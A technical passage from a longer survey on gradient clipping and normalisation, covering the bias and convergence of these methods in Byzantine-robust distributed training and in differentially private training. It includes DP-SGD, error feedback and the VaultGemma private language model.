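The bias arises because the server clips each gradient before averaging. Suppose two workers send (4, 0) and (0, 1), whose average is (2, 0.5). Clipping this average to length 1 gives (0.97, 0.24), which points the same way. Clipping each gradient first gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose average, (0.5, 0.5), points 31° away from the true average. In the ten-worker example, clipping each gradient reverses the direction at θ = 0.5, where the true average gradient is −0.5 but the average of the clipped gradients is +0.25.

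If the gradients are exact, clipping the average costs only time. Let F be the amount by which the starting loss exceeds its minimum, and γ the learning rate. Koloskova and colleagues proved that the average gradient length over T steps is then at most of order

√(F/(γT)) + F/(γTC)

The first term is the usual bound without clipping. Clipping adds the second term, which shrinks faster as T grows. If C is at least the gradient length that training is meant to reach, clipping at most doubles the bound.

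The delay comes at the start, because no step can be longer than γC. With γ = 1, plain averaging takes the ten-worker model from θ = 100 to 1 in one step, while clipping the average at 2 takes 50 steps.

But if the server clips or normalises the average, one Byzantine worker can control its direction. Defending against such attacks therefore requires clipping each worker's gradient before averaging, which introduces some bias.

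### Bias from gradient noise

Clipping each gradient separately can cause bias even when all workers have the same data. Suppose each worker's random batch pulls the model towards 10 with probability 0.1 and towards 0 otherwise. The expected gradients are the same as in the ten-worker example, so clipping at 2 again leads the model to 2/9. Adding workers does not reduce the bias, because it is the same in every worker's clipped gradient.

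The bias comes from asymmetric noise. If the noise is symmetric, clipping removes equal amounts on opposite sides and leaves the expected direction unchanged.

At the best model, clipping gradients to length C introduces a bias of at most σ²/C, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the noise. The true gradient there is zero, so a worker's gradient x is pure noise and ‖x‖² averages at most σ². Clipping shortens x only if ‖x‖ is greater than C, and the length it removes is then less than ‖x‖²/C.

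Koloskova and colleagues proved a matching result for training as a whole. With a small enough learning rate and enough steps, the squared length of the gradient falls to the order of

min(σ², σ⁴/C²)

They also proved that no better guarantee is possible in general. For any clipping threshold C up to 2σ, where σ is the noise level, there is a loss on which clipped training can settle only where the gradient's length is at least σ/12. For larger C, this lower bound is σ²/(6C).

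In this proof's losses, as in the example, most batches pull towards 0 and a few towards a distant point. In the example σ is 3, and C = 9 removes the bias. But if about one batch in 35 pulled towards 18 instead, σ would still be 3, and clipping at 9 would leave a gradient of 0.25 at the final model. Knowing the variance is therefore not enough to choose a limit that removes the bias. A limit above the greatest possible length of the noise would remove it, but some noise, such as Gaussian noise, has no greatest length.

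Koloskova and colleagues also tested clipping on a quadratic loss with 100 parameters and asymmetric noise. Lowering the learning rate shortened the final gradients in unclipped training but not in clipped training.

If a worker averages a batch of b examples before clipping, σ² falls by a factor of b, and when C is large the bound on the bias falls by the same factor. Private training clips each example's gradient separately, so it does not get this reduction.

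### Clipping a fixed share of gradients

*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) extends the analysis to a limit that changes with the gradients. The limit is the quantile of gradient lengths that a fraction s of gradients exceed. If the noise has variance at most σ², the bound on the squared gradient length contains a term proportional to sσ², which does not shrink with more steps or a smaller learning rate.

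Clipping at the median gradient length can cause this bias. In one example, half the batches pull the model towards 0 and half towards −10, so the best model is θ = −5. When θ is above 0, the two possible gradients are θ and θ + 10, and we take θ as their median length. Clipping shortens the larger gradient to θ, so a model that starts above 0 stops at 0 instead of −5.

Clipping fewer and fewer gradients as training proceeds can remove the bias. Shulgin shows that it disappears if s and the learning rate both shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average squared gradient then falls as 1/√T, the usual rate for noisy gradients. Using a larger fixed limit C for longer runs also works in theory. The analysis assumes the server knows the exact quantile, which in practice it can only estimate.

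This remedy does not suit a server that must withstand attacks. Once s falls below f/n, the Byzantine workers can send the longest vectors in every round and so set the limit.

### Why normalised steps do not shrink

Normalisation can also stop a model from settling at a minimum. Suppose the loss is θ²/2, the model is at θ = 0.05, and the learning rate is fixed at 0.1. The gradient is 0.05, so an ordinary step has length 0.005 and moves the model slightly closer to 0. Normalisation changes the gradient to 1, so the step has length 0.1 and the model lands at −0.05. The next step returns it to 0.05, and it alternates between these two points forever. Clipping at a threshold of C = 1 avoids this because it leaves gradients shorter than 1 unchanged.

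A smaller learning rate reduces the jumps. Suppose the gradient is exact and changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. A descent inequality from Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, then implies that the average gradient length over T normalised steps is at most

F/(γT) + Lγ/2

In the example, L = 1 and γ = 0.1, so the second term is 0.05, which is the gradient length at which the model gets stuck. If γ is proportional to 1/√T, both terms fall as 1/√T. Ordinary gradient descent converges equally fast with a constant learning rate.

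With noisy gradients, a smaller learning rate is not enough, because near a minimum the normalised vector can point mostly in a random direction. Worker momentum reduces the noise. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, analyse a run of K rounds with a learning rate proportional to K^(−3/4) and 1 − β = 1/√K, where β is the momentum parameter. Three sources of error are then of the same order:

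- Momentum averages roughly the last √K gradients, which reduces the noise to the order of K^(−1/4).
- During those √K rounds, the model moves a distance of order √K · K^(−3/4) = K^(−1/4), so the older gradients are out of date by about that much.
- The starting loss contributes F/(γK), which is also of order K^(−1/4).

The gradient length therefore falls as K^(−1/4), the same order as for ordinary training with noisy gradients. For 10,000 rounds, this schedule gives β = 0.99 and a learning rate one thousandth of its base value. Both settings depend on K, so the number of rounds must be known in advance.

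### Carrying forward what clipping removed

Error feedback keeps the part of a gradient that clipping removes and sends it later. In the method of *Clip21* (2023), the server and worker i share a running estimate vᵢ of that worker's gradient gᵢ. In each round, the worker sends only the clipped difference, and both update the estimate:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + clip(gᵢ − vᵢ)

The server then takes a step using the average of the estimates.

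In the ten-worker example, the tenth worker's gradient at θ = 1 is −9. With C = 2 and the model held fixed, the estimate of this gradient moves from 0 to −2, −4, −6, −8 and −9. The server has the full gradient after five rounds, so the model can settle at 1 instead of 2/9.

Of course, the model normally moves during these rounds. For a single worker with exact gradients, let eₖ be the distance between the gradient and its estimate before round k's update. *Clip21* proves that

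eₖ₊₁ ≤ max(0, eₖ − C) + Lγ‖vₖ‖

Each round reduces the gap by C, and the model's movement increases it by at most Lγ‖vₖ‖. If the learning rate is small enough to keep this increase below C by a fixed margin, the gap eventually falls below C and clipping no longer removes anything. Noise would change the gap randomly in every round, so some clipping could continue.

Shulgin describes a related method, α-NormEC, that replaces clipping with smoothed normalisation, which divides a vector by its length plus a constant α. The result always has length below 1, and very short vectors remain short. The gradient length falls as 1/√K over K rounds, the best possible order for smooth losses, even with no limit on how much honest workers' data differ. This rate is faster than the one guaranteed for Clip21. Choosing Clip21's settings also requires knowing how far the starting loss is above its minimum.

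Both guarantees assume honest workers. Error feedback weakens clipping as a defence because clipping then limits only how fast a Byzantine worker's influence grows, not how large it can become. If such a worker sends a difference of length 2 in the same direction every round, its estimate has length 2,000 after 1,000 rounds. To withstand attacks, the server would need to combine the estimates with a robust rule.

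### Heavy-tailed noise

Shortening gradients can also help honest workers, particularly when a few gradients are extremely long. Noise is heavy-tailed if its variance may be infinite and only a lower moment is known to be finite. The usual condition is that, for some q between 1 and 2,

E‖g − ∇L(θ)‖^q ≤ M^q

where g is a worker's noisy gradient and M is a constant. At q = 2 this is the ordinary bound on the variance, and a smaller q allows more extreme noise.

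Suppose the length of the noise exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), for x ≥ 1. Half of all gradients have noise shorter than 1.6, but the longest noise among 10,000 gradients typically has a length of several hundred. A single step along such a gradient can undo a lot of training. The noise has infinite variance, so the usual guarantees for plain averaging do not apply.

Clipping a gradient g to a length of at most C makes the variance finite, because the clipped vector's squared length is at most C^(2−q)‖g‖^q, which has a finite average. When the true gradient is small, the bias is at most of order M^q/C^(q−1). Raising C reduces the bias but increases the variance.

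With the best compromise, Shulgin shows that the gradient length falls as

T^(−(q−1)/(3q−2))

which matches the known lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. At q = 2 the exponent is −1/4, so halving the gradient takes 16 times as many steps. At q = 1.5 the exponent is −1/5, and halving takes 32 times as many. Bolatov and colleagues note that normalised momentum can also handle heavy-tailed noise, with no clipping limit to choose.

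A robust rule alone is not a full substitute for shortening gradients. It can tolerate f outliers, but under heavy-tailed noise more than f honest workers may send extreme gradients in the same round. Tao and colleagues compared light-tailed and heavy-tailed noise on CIFAR-10, using three rules after nearest-neighbour mixing. Heavy-tailed noise lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 46.9% for Krum, from 46.4% to 39.1% for the geometric median, and from 48.2% to 40.3% for the trimmed mean.

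In their own method, each honest worker clips its latest gradient, adds it to its momentum and sends the momentum. The server applies a robust rule, normalises the result and takes a step. Here clipping deals with noise in the honest workers' gradients, and the robust rule deals with Byzantine workers, who may ignore the instruction to clip.

The theorem assumes smooth losses and a constant bound G on the disagreement between honest workers, so B = 0. It also assumes that the q-th moment of the gradients themselves is bounded at every model, which is much more restrictive than bounding the noise. Even the ten-worker example violates this assumption, because its gradients grow without bound as θ moves away from the targets.

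If the robust rule's κ is of order f/n, the average gradient length over T rounds is, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, at most of order

((1/n + √(f/n)) / T)^((q−1)/(3q−2)) + √(f/n) · G

The first term measures speed, and the second is the unavoidable error from heterogeneity. With 100 workers and none of them Byzantine, 1/n + √(f/n) is 0.01. One Byzantine worker raises it to 0.11, so the bound requires about 11 times as many rounds. Tao and colleagues give a bound for the average over many runs that has f/n in place of the square root, which reduces the factor to about two. The high-probability bound is slower but covers almost every individual run, which matters if a model is too expensive to train twice.

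They claim the same rate for a version in which workers clip their momentum instead of their gradients. The proof relies on a lemma implying that the momentum vanishes as β approaches 1. This is not true in general, because if a worker's gradient is the same in every round, its momentum approaches that gradient for any β below 1.

The experiments used ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and very heterogeneous data. The table gives the final accuracy with nearest-neighbour mixing and the geometric median. The baseline is the same robust training without clipping.

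| Attack | MNIST, baseline | MNIST, new method | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Little Is Enough" | 87.1% | 89.9% | 36.9% | 40.5% |
| Label-flipping | 91.8% | 94.6% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| Sign-flipping | 72.5% | 87.5% | 18.6% | 21.7% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 91.7% | 94.6% | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| Mimic | 91.0% | 94.4% | 42.2% | 47.8% |

The new method did better in every case, and it also did better with Krum and the trimmed mean. CIFAR-10 accuracy was low because the network had only one hidden layer, but the method kept its advantage with a larger convolutional network. Moderate clipping limits, between 0.4 and 0.6, worked best.

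The cause of the gains is less clear. The baseline comes from earlier work that did not normalise the server's step, so the comparison does not separate the effect of clipping from that of normalisation. To vary how heavy-tailed the noise was, the researchers changed the heterogeneity of the data, relying on earlier evidence that more heterogeneous data produce heavier tails. Clipping may therefore have helped partly by reducing the effects of heterogeneity itself.

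### Losses that curve more where they are steep

Shortening gradients can also speed up training when the gradients have no noise. The ordinary smoothness assumption sets a single limit L on how fast the gradient changes. L has to cover the most sharply curved region, so the learning rate can be no larger than about 1/L everywhere.

The loss θ⁴/4 illustrates the difficulty because its gradient, θ³, and its curvature both grow quickly away from 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent from θ = 5 goes to −7.5, then to 34.7, and diverges. Clipping at C = 1 limits each step to 0.1. Clipped descent reaches θ = 1 after 40 steps, and from there unclipped steps take it towards 0. A much smaller learning rate would also prevent divergence, but would make progress near 0 even slower.

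(L₀, L₁)-smoothness describes losses of this kind by letting the limit grow with the gradient:

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁‖∇L(θ)‖) · ‖θ − θ′‖

for any θ and θ′ at most 1/L₁ apart. Setting L₁ = 0 gives ordinary smoothness. Koloskova and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that neural networks behave in this way. In one language model, the curvature late in training could be 1,000 times smaller than at the start.

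Clipped training can provably use a learning rate of up to 1/(9(L₀ + C·L₁)), which does not depend on the longest gradient. If L₀, L₁ and C are all 1 and gradients can be up to 1,000 long, the clipped method can use a learning rate of 1/18, while a guarantee based on the greatest curvature allows only about 1/1,001. Where gradients are shorter than C, the clipped method's steps can therefore be over 50 times as long.

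A Byzantine worker could try to push the model into a steep region, where an ordinary step might be disastrous. Bolatov and colleagues prevent such steps with essentially the same method as Yang and colleagues, who normalise a robust rule's output. Yang and colleagues assumed ordinary smoothness and similar data, while Bolatov and colleagues allow (L₀, L₁)-smooth losses and disagreement between honest workers up to a constant G, and assume that the noise has bounded variance.

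With the learning rate and momentum schedule described earlier, the smallest expected gradient length over K rounds is at most the sum of a term of order K^(−1/4) and a remaining error of 4κG. This κ comes from a robustness definition that uses lengths instead of squared lengths, so its values differ from those in the earlier tables. The base learning rate must be at most 1/(2L₁), and smaller still if κ is large.

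Bolatov and colleagues tested the normalised method with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine, using nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, the geometric median or a coordinate-wise rule. They compared it with ordinary momentum at a constant learning rate and at one that decayed like the normalised method's. Under sign-flipping, on MNIST images sorted by digit, the normalised method had about 86% accuracy, compared with 82% for momentum with the decaying rate and 77% to 79% with the constant one. No method was consistently better under label-flipping or under an attack that sent the honest average multiplied by −2 after 50 rounds.

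Normalisation helped most clearly on the loss ‖θ‖⁴ with ten parameters, which the researchers chose because it is (L₀, L₁)-smooth but not smooth in the ordinary sense. The final gradient was about half as long as with a constant learning rate, and normalisation beat the decaying rate by more. A small language model trained on Shakespeare also did best with normalisation in most settings.

The experiments kept β at 0.9 and reduced the learning rate as 1/√k in round k, a schedule that the theorem's proof does not cover. Under sign-flipping attacks on MNIST, any β from 0.9 to 0.99 worked better than smaller values, but the best learning rate varied between settings and needed careful tuning.

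## Clipping in differentially private training

Differentially private training clips gradients to protect the people whose data the model learns from, rather than to protect the model from harmful workers as in earlier sections. This protection matters because models can memorise their training data. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an example in which the language model GPT-2, given the right opening words, produced a real person's name, phone number and email address from its training text.

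### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Training involves random choices, so each dataset can lead to many different models, each with some probability. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under this definition, one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small extra probability δ. The factor e^ε is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. With N records, δ should be well below 1/N, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/N.

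*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) considers an attacker who knows the training procedure, sees the final parameters and may control every record except the one under attack. Like guarantees against Byzantine workers, the privacy guarantee does not depend on the attacker's ignorance.

The usual way to hide a record is to add random noise to what the procedure computes from the data. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the result. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity gives a privacy guarantee that depends on σ, the noise multiplier.

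### DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues applied this idea to every step of training. Their method, DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. It includes each of the N examples in the batch with probability q.
2. It computes each example's gradient gᵢ separately and clips it to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size B = qN and takes a step.

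The vector used for the step is therefore

(1/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

Adding or removing one example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, so C is the sensitivity. Without clipping, the sensitivity has no limit. Suppose a few hundred examples have gradients of length about 1, the noise has standard deviation 10, and one unusual record has a gradient of length 10,000. Anyone who sees the noisy sum can then easily tell whether that record is present. Noise with standard deviation 10,000 would hide that record, but it would not hide one with a gradient of length one million.

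Some theoretical analyses avoid clipping by assuming a known upper limit on gradient length. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, point out that such a limit is usually impossible to compute for a deep network. Adding noise only to the finished model does not help either. Abadi and colleagues explain that there is generally no useful bound on how much one record affects the final parameters, and adding enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

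Every step uses up some privacy. By the theorem of Abadi and colleagues, σ has to be at least a constant times

q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε

for T steps, so four times as many steps require twice the noise multiplier. With 1% of the data per batch, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, their method of adding up the privacy loss gives ε = 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier method gives 9.34 for the same run. C does not appear in the formula because the noise grows in proportion to it.

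### The trade-off in C

In a model with d parameters, the noise in each step has a length of about σC√d/B. With a million parameters, σ = 1 and B = 1,000, this is about C, the maximum length of the average clipped gradient. The noise is proportional to C, but lowering C to reduce the noise can increase the clipping bias.

In the example with ten honest workers, suppose each worker stands for one person's record and every step uses all ten. Clipping at 9 removes the bias but adds noise with standard deviation 0.9σ to each step. Clipping at 2 reduces the standard deviation to 0.2σ, but training then settles around 2/9 instead of 1.

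Once C is below the length of the shortest gradient, reducing it further shrinks the clipped gradients and the noise by the same factor, and a larger learning rate makes up for both. Bu and colleagues note that the best private results on large models often used values of C this small. In one set of GPT-2 experiments with C = 0.1, clipping shortened every gradient at every step.

A limit that is too large can severely reduce accuracy. In experiments on ImageNet that Bu and colleagues reproduced, doubling the best limit cut accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it cut accuracy to 0.1%. Longer steps may explain part of this fall, since a larger limit increases both step length and noise.

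### Examples, users and workers

Robust and private training share the clipping formula but differ in almost everything around it.

| | Clipping in robust training | Clipping in DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Whose contribution it bounds | One worker's | One example's; variants bound a user's or a worker's |
| Who enforces the bound | The server, because Byzantine workers may ignore it | Whoever computes the gradients, who must follow the procedure |
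| Is noise added? | Usually not | Yes, in proportion to C |
| What it promises | f Byzantine workers contribute at most fC/n to the average | The model reveals little about any one contribution |

Clipping a worker's average gradient does not protect individual examples the way DP-SGD does. Suppose a worker has 100 examples, the clipping threshold C is 1, and 99 of the gradients are +1. Without the last example, the sum divided by 100 is 0.99. If the last gradient is −1,000, the average becomes −9.01, which clipping shortens to −1, so one example has changed the result by 1.99. If the worker instead clips each gradient before averaging, as in DP-SGD, the result changes only from 0.99 to 0.98.

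In general, one of b examples can change a clipped average by up to 2C, but an average of clipped gradients by at most C/b. Giving an example the same protection with a clipped average would therefore take 2b times as much noise, or 200 times as much here. Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping after averaging is usually enough outside private training.

The right unit to clip depends on who needs protection. If each worker is one person's phone, the natural choice is to clip the phone's whole update. Clipping only each example would not be enough, because someone with 500 examples could contribute 500 times as much as someone with one.

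### When symmetry cancels the bias

Smaller clipping limits require less added noise, so it matters how much bias they cause. Chen and colleagues illustrate this bias with two problems like the ten-worker example, with one target per data example and C = 1.

With targets of −3, −3 and 9, clipping again causes a bias: the best model is θ = 1, but training settles at −2.5.

With targets of −3 and 3, the best model is θ = 0. But for any θ between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients are +1 and −1, which cancel, so θ does not change.

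The gradients for the targets −3 and 3 are symmetric around the true gradient. At θ = 1, for example, they are 4 and −2, each 3 away from the true gradient of 1. Clipping can stall the model here, but it never pushes it the wrong way. Chen and colleagues prove that clipping never pushes the model the wrong way when the noise is symmetric. Their proof pairs each deviation ξ from the true gradient ∇L with its opposite, −ξ. If either ∇L + ξ or ∇L − ξ points against ∇L, the other is longer and points along ∇L at least as strongly as the first points against it. After clipping, it therefore still contributes at least as much as the first, so the sum of the pair never points against ∇L.

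How much progress remains depends on the probability p that a deviation is shorter than C/4. If ∇L is no longer than 3C/4, the expected inner product of the clipped gradient with ∇L is at least

p · ‖∇L‖²

For targets of −3 and 3, every deviation has length 3, so p = 0 and the theorem does not rule out the model stalling. For DP-SGD with N examples, Chen and colleagues bound the error by a term of order √d/(Nε) plus a bias term that measures how far the gradients are from a symmetric distribution.

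They tested whether real gradients are symmetric by training small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with C = 1 and σ = 1.1, and projecting the gradients onto random planes. The projections were lopsided before training and became more symmetric during it. A few projections cannot establish symmetry in thousands of dimensions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) consider the symmetry assumption unrealistic in *Normalized/Clipped SGD with Perturbation for Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization*.

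Symmetry also does not fully explain why very small limits work. If clipping shortens every gradient, as in the GPT-2 experiments, p is zero whenever ∇L is shorter than 3C/4, and the theorem then does not guarantee any progress.

For asymmetric gradients, Chen and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to each example's gradient before clipping, much as adding random noise before taking signs reduces the bias of a majority vote. This noise does not itself provide privacy. If its standard deviation is k, the bias is at most of order 1/k², but the noise may slow training. The method worked on the two problems above and on one with ten parameters. It is less promising for large models, because the bound is useful only if the added noise is often shorter than C/4. With a million parameters, k must be below about C/4,000, which makes the bound very weak.

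### Normalising each example's gradient

If the best limits shorten nearly every gradient, DP-SGD is already close to normalisation. In 2022, two groups therefore proposed to replace clipping with normalisation and so avoid choosing C. Bu and colleagues call their method automatic clipping. It applies the smoothed normalisation that α-NormEC later adopted, replacing each example's gradient g with

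g / (‖g‖ + γ)

where γ is a small constant, 0.01 by default. The result is always shorter than 1, so the noise and the privacy guarantee are the same as for clipping at C = 1. Any other limit would multiply both the gradients and the noise by the same number. In ordinary gradient descent this is equivalent to changing the learning rate. In Adam, a popular method that divides each step by a running measure of gradient size, the number cancels out.

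Normalisation also amplifies small gradients. Late in training, gradients may be much shorter than C, while the noise stays proportional to C and obscures them. Clipping at 1 leaves a gradient of length 0.01 unchanged, but automatic clipping lengthens it to 0.5, which makes its signal 50 times as strong relative to the same noise.

The constant γ preserves some information about length. With targets of −3 and 3, full normalisation stalls at every point between them. With γ = 0.01, the average at θ = 1 is 0.0012, which has the right sign but is about 800 times smaller than the true gradient. Privacy noise can easily hide a signal this weak. Bu and colleagues prove that, with symmetric noise and γ above zero, the gradient length falls as T^(−1/4) over T steps, the same rate as in ordinary training. Without γ, their bound never falls below the noise level of a single example's gradient.

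The experiments compared automatic clipping with ordinary clipping on several image tasks, including classifying images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and predicting 40 attributes of a face in CelebA.

| Task | ε | Clipping | Automatic clipping | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 98.04% | 98.15% | 99.11% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained model | 2 | 92.44% | 92.70% | 94.42% |
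| ImageNette | 8 | 60.29% | 60.71% | 71.11% |
| CelebA | 8 | 87.52% | 87.58% | 90.30% |

The gains were small compared with the accuracy lost to private training. Bu and colleagues call the gains on all the image datasets statistically significant, but the CelebA gain of 0.06 points is smaller than ordinary clipping's margin of error of 0.15. On language tasks, automatic clipping did about as well as ordinary clipping. Its main benefit is that it needs less tuning, a fifth of the usual effort by their estimate.

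Yang and colleagues proposed DP-NSGD, which uses the same formula with a constant r in place of γ. Their analysis does not assume symmetry. In its simplest case, it assumes that no example's gradient is ever more than τ away from the true gradient. The bound for DP-NSGD contains a privacy term proportional to r^(3/4), which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a bias term that does not:

8τ² · (r + 2τ) / (r · (r + τ))

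At r = 2τ, the bias term is 5.3τ. Raising r to 10τ reduces the bias term to 0.9τ but makes the privacy term 3.3 times as large.

The bound for DP-SGD has no such bias term, but it requires C to be greater than 2τ. Every gradient near a minimum is then shorter than C, so clipping has no effect there. The theorem for DP-NSGD requires r to be greater than τ. If the deviations are larger than 1, the theorem does not cover the values of r that Yang and colleagues tested, which ranged from 0.0001 to 1.

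In those tests, a network with 270,000 parameters was trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 4 and 8. The accuracy of DP-NSGD hardly depended on r, so only the learning rate needed careful tuning, whereas DP-SGD needed the right combination of learning rate and C. Tuning also affects privacy, because every run uses the private data again. With a better learning-rate schedule, both methods reached about 66% accuracy, compared with 90.4% without privacy.

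Yang and colleagues suggest that amplification also gives correctly classified examples, which have short gradients, more influence relative to misclassified ones. This could explain why normalisation reached similar accuracy to clipping even though it reduced the training loss less.

### Error feedback with private noise

Error feedback can remove the bias of normalisation, but privacy noise complicates it. In *Smoothed Normalization for Efficient Distributed Private Optimization*, Shulgin, Khirirat and Richtárik (2025) adapted α-NormEC to this setting. Each worker normalises the difference between its gradient and its running estimate, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result to the server. The bound and the noise therefore apply to each worker's gradient as a whole, and the server never receives the exact vector. The server averages the noisy vectors, multiplies the average by β and adds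 the result to its own estimate. It then takes a step of fixed length γ in the direction given by that estimate.

The noise accumulates because each round adds more of it to the server's estimate. After K rounds, the smallest expected gradient length so far is at most about

F/(γK) + 2R + Lγ/2 + 2βs√K

Here F is the amount by which the starting loss exceeds its minimum, s is the noise level, L limits how fast the gradient changes, and R is the largest initial gap between a worker's gradient and its estimate. A smaller β reduces the accumulated noise but also requires a smaller γ, which slows training. With the best balance for n workers, Shulgin and colleagues obtain an error of order

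(d · log(1/δ) / (nε²))^(1/4) + 2R

The first term also contains a factor that depends on R and α. If that factor stays the same, halving the term takes 16 times as many workers.

They present this as the first convergence guarantee for private distributed training on such losses that accounts for the bias. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because if all estimates start at zero, R is the length of the longest initial gradient, and 2R alone is at least twice the length of the average gradient at the start. A smaller R requires estimates close to the workers' real gradients, but the server needs the average of these estimates, and sending it without noise could reveal private data.

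The stated result also requires α to be greater than about βK, which keeps the bound above twice the initial gradient length for any R. The underlying theorem holds without this condition, so a smaller α should fix the result.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 300 rounds, α-NormEC reached 72.2% accuracy when the server normalised its step and 77.6% when it did not. The theorem covers only the version with server normalisation, which was less accurate but much easier to tune. For small β, its accuracy varied by at most 6 points across learning rates, compared with 40 points for the other version. Without server normalisation, α-NormEC converged faster than a private version of Clip21. Shulgin and colleagues give ε as 8, but this is approximate because their noise formula omits the constant needed for an exact guarantee.

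### A language model trained with DP-SGD

Google used DP-SGD at a larger scale to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start, at the time of its release.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens |
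| Steps | 100,000 |
| ε | At most 2 |
| δ | At most 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁰ |

Sinha and colleagues do not give the clipping limit they used for VaultGemma. They built on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, in which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) used C = 1 for smaller models and checked that this limit shortened most gradients. The limit for VaultGemma may have been different.

The noise is tolerable because the batch is huge. With VaultGemma's settings, the noise in each step is about 0.04C long. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19C long. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, nearly 50 times as many as were used to train Covenant-72B, a model 72 times the size.

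Noise also limits how large a model should be, because the length of the noise vector grows with √d. McKenna and colleagues found that the best model size for a given amount of computation is typically at least ten times smaller with privacy than without. Beyond some point, extra computation barely helps unless the dataset or ε grows too.

The guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or a person. Long documents may span several sequences, and some documents appear in the training mixture up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the standard rule for groups of records gives ε = 14, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of over a million.

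Actual memorisation appears to be very low. Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

The model is much less capable than a recent non-private model of the same size. The table gives its scores on tests of school science (ARC-Easy), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) and factual knowledge (TriviaQA).

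| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B (private) | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports a gap in the factual accuracy of longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 training data and recipe.

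## Private and robust training in the same run

Hospitals that train a model together may need to protect patients' records and also guard against a faulty or malicious (Byzantine) hospital. Private and robust training both clip vectors to a maximum length C, but one clipping step does not provide both privacy and robustness. Each hospital does the clipping that protects its own patients, so a Byzantine hospital can skip it. The server can clip or compare the vectors it receives, but without noise this does not protect any patient's record. If the hospitals add the noise before sending their vectors, the server has to decide which vectors to trust when they may consist almost entirely of noise.

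### Noise added by each worker

Workers have to add noise themselves if they do not trust the server with their exact gradients. Suppose the model has one million parameters, and each worker clips its gradient to a maximum length of C = 1 and adds noise with standard deviation 1 to every coordinate. The noise vector is then about √1,000,000 = 1,000 long. Because the noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, a gradient of length 1 adds only about 0.0005 to the total length. The length of the noise varies by about 0.7 from one draw to the next, so the server cannot tell from a vector's length whether it contains a full gradient or none.

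A limit of 1,000 lets a Byzantine worker send a noise-free vector of length 1,000 in a harmful direction, a thousand times as long as any honest signal. A limit of 1 does not help, because it shortens the attack and the honest signals by the same factor. With the noise, the cosine between an honest vector and the true gradient is about 0.001 at best. By the condition for normalised gradients, attackers can stop progress once they exceed one worker in 1,001. The honest workers' noise partly cancels over many rounds, but attackers can push in the same direction every round.

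Distances do not distinguish the Byzantine vector either. Two honest vectors are about 1,414 apart, and the Byzantine vector is also about 1,414 from each of them, so Krum's distance-based scores do not favour the honest vectors. The error allowed for a robust rule also grows, because it depends on the spread of the honest vectors. With 17 workers, one of them Byzantine, the spread is about 940,000, and even the smallest possible κ, 0.067, allows an error of length 250.

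If a worker clips the gradients of b records before averaging them, the noise can be b times smaller. In this example, the batch must contain 1,000 records for the noise to be as short as the longest possible signal, and the required batch size grows with √d for a model with d parameters.

Privacy noise also interferes with adaptive limits. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) clips gradients at the median length of the previous round's updates, which already contain this noise. Because the noise is proportional to the limit, each limit affects the next. With a million parameters, a noise multiplier of 1 and one local step at a learning rate of 0.01, the noise in an update is about ten times as long as the limit, so the limit would grow tenfold every round. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it would shrink to its preset minimum. Wang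 and colleagues designed the method for unstable training rather than for attacks, and acknowledge that observed lengths can be noisy and biased.

### Noise added once by a trusted server

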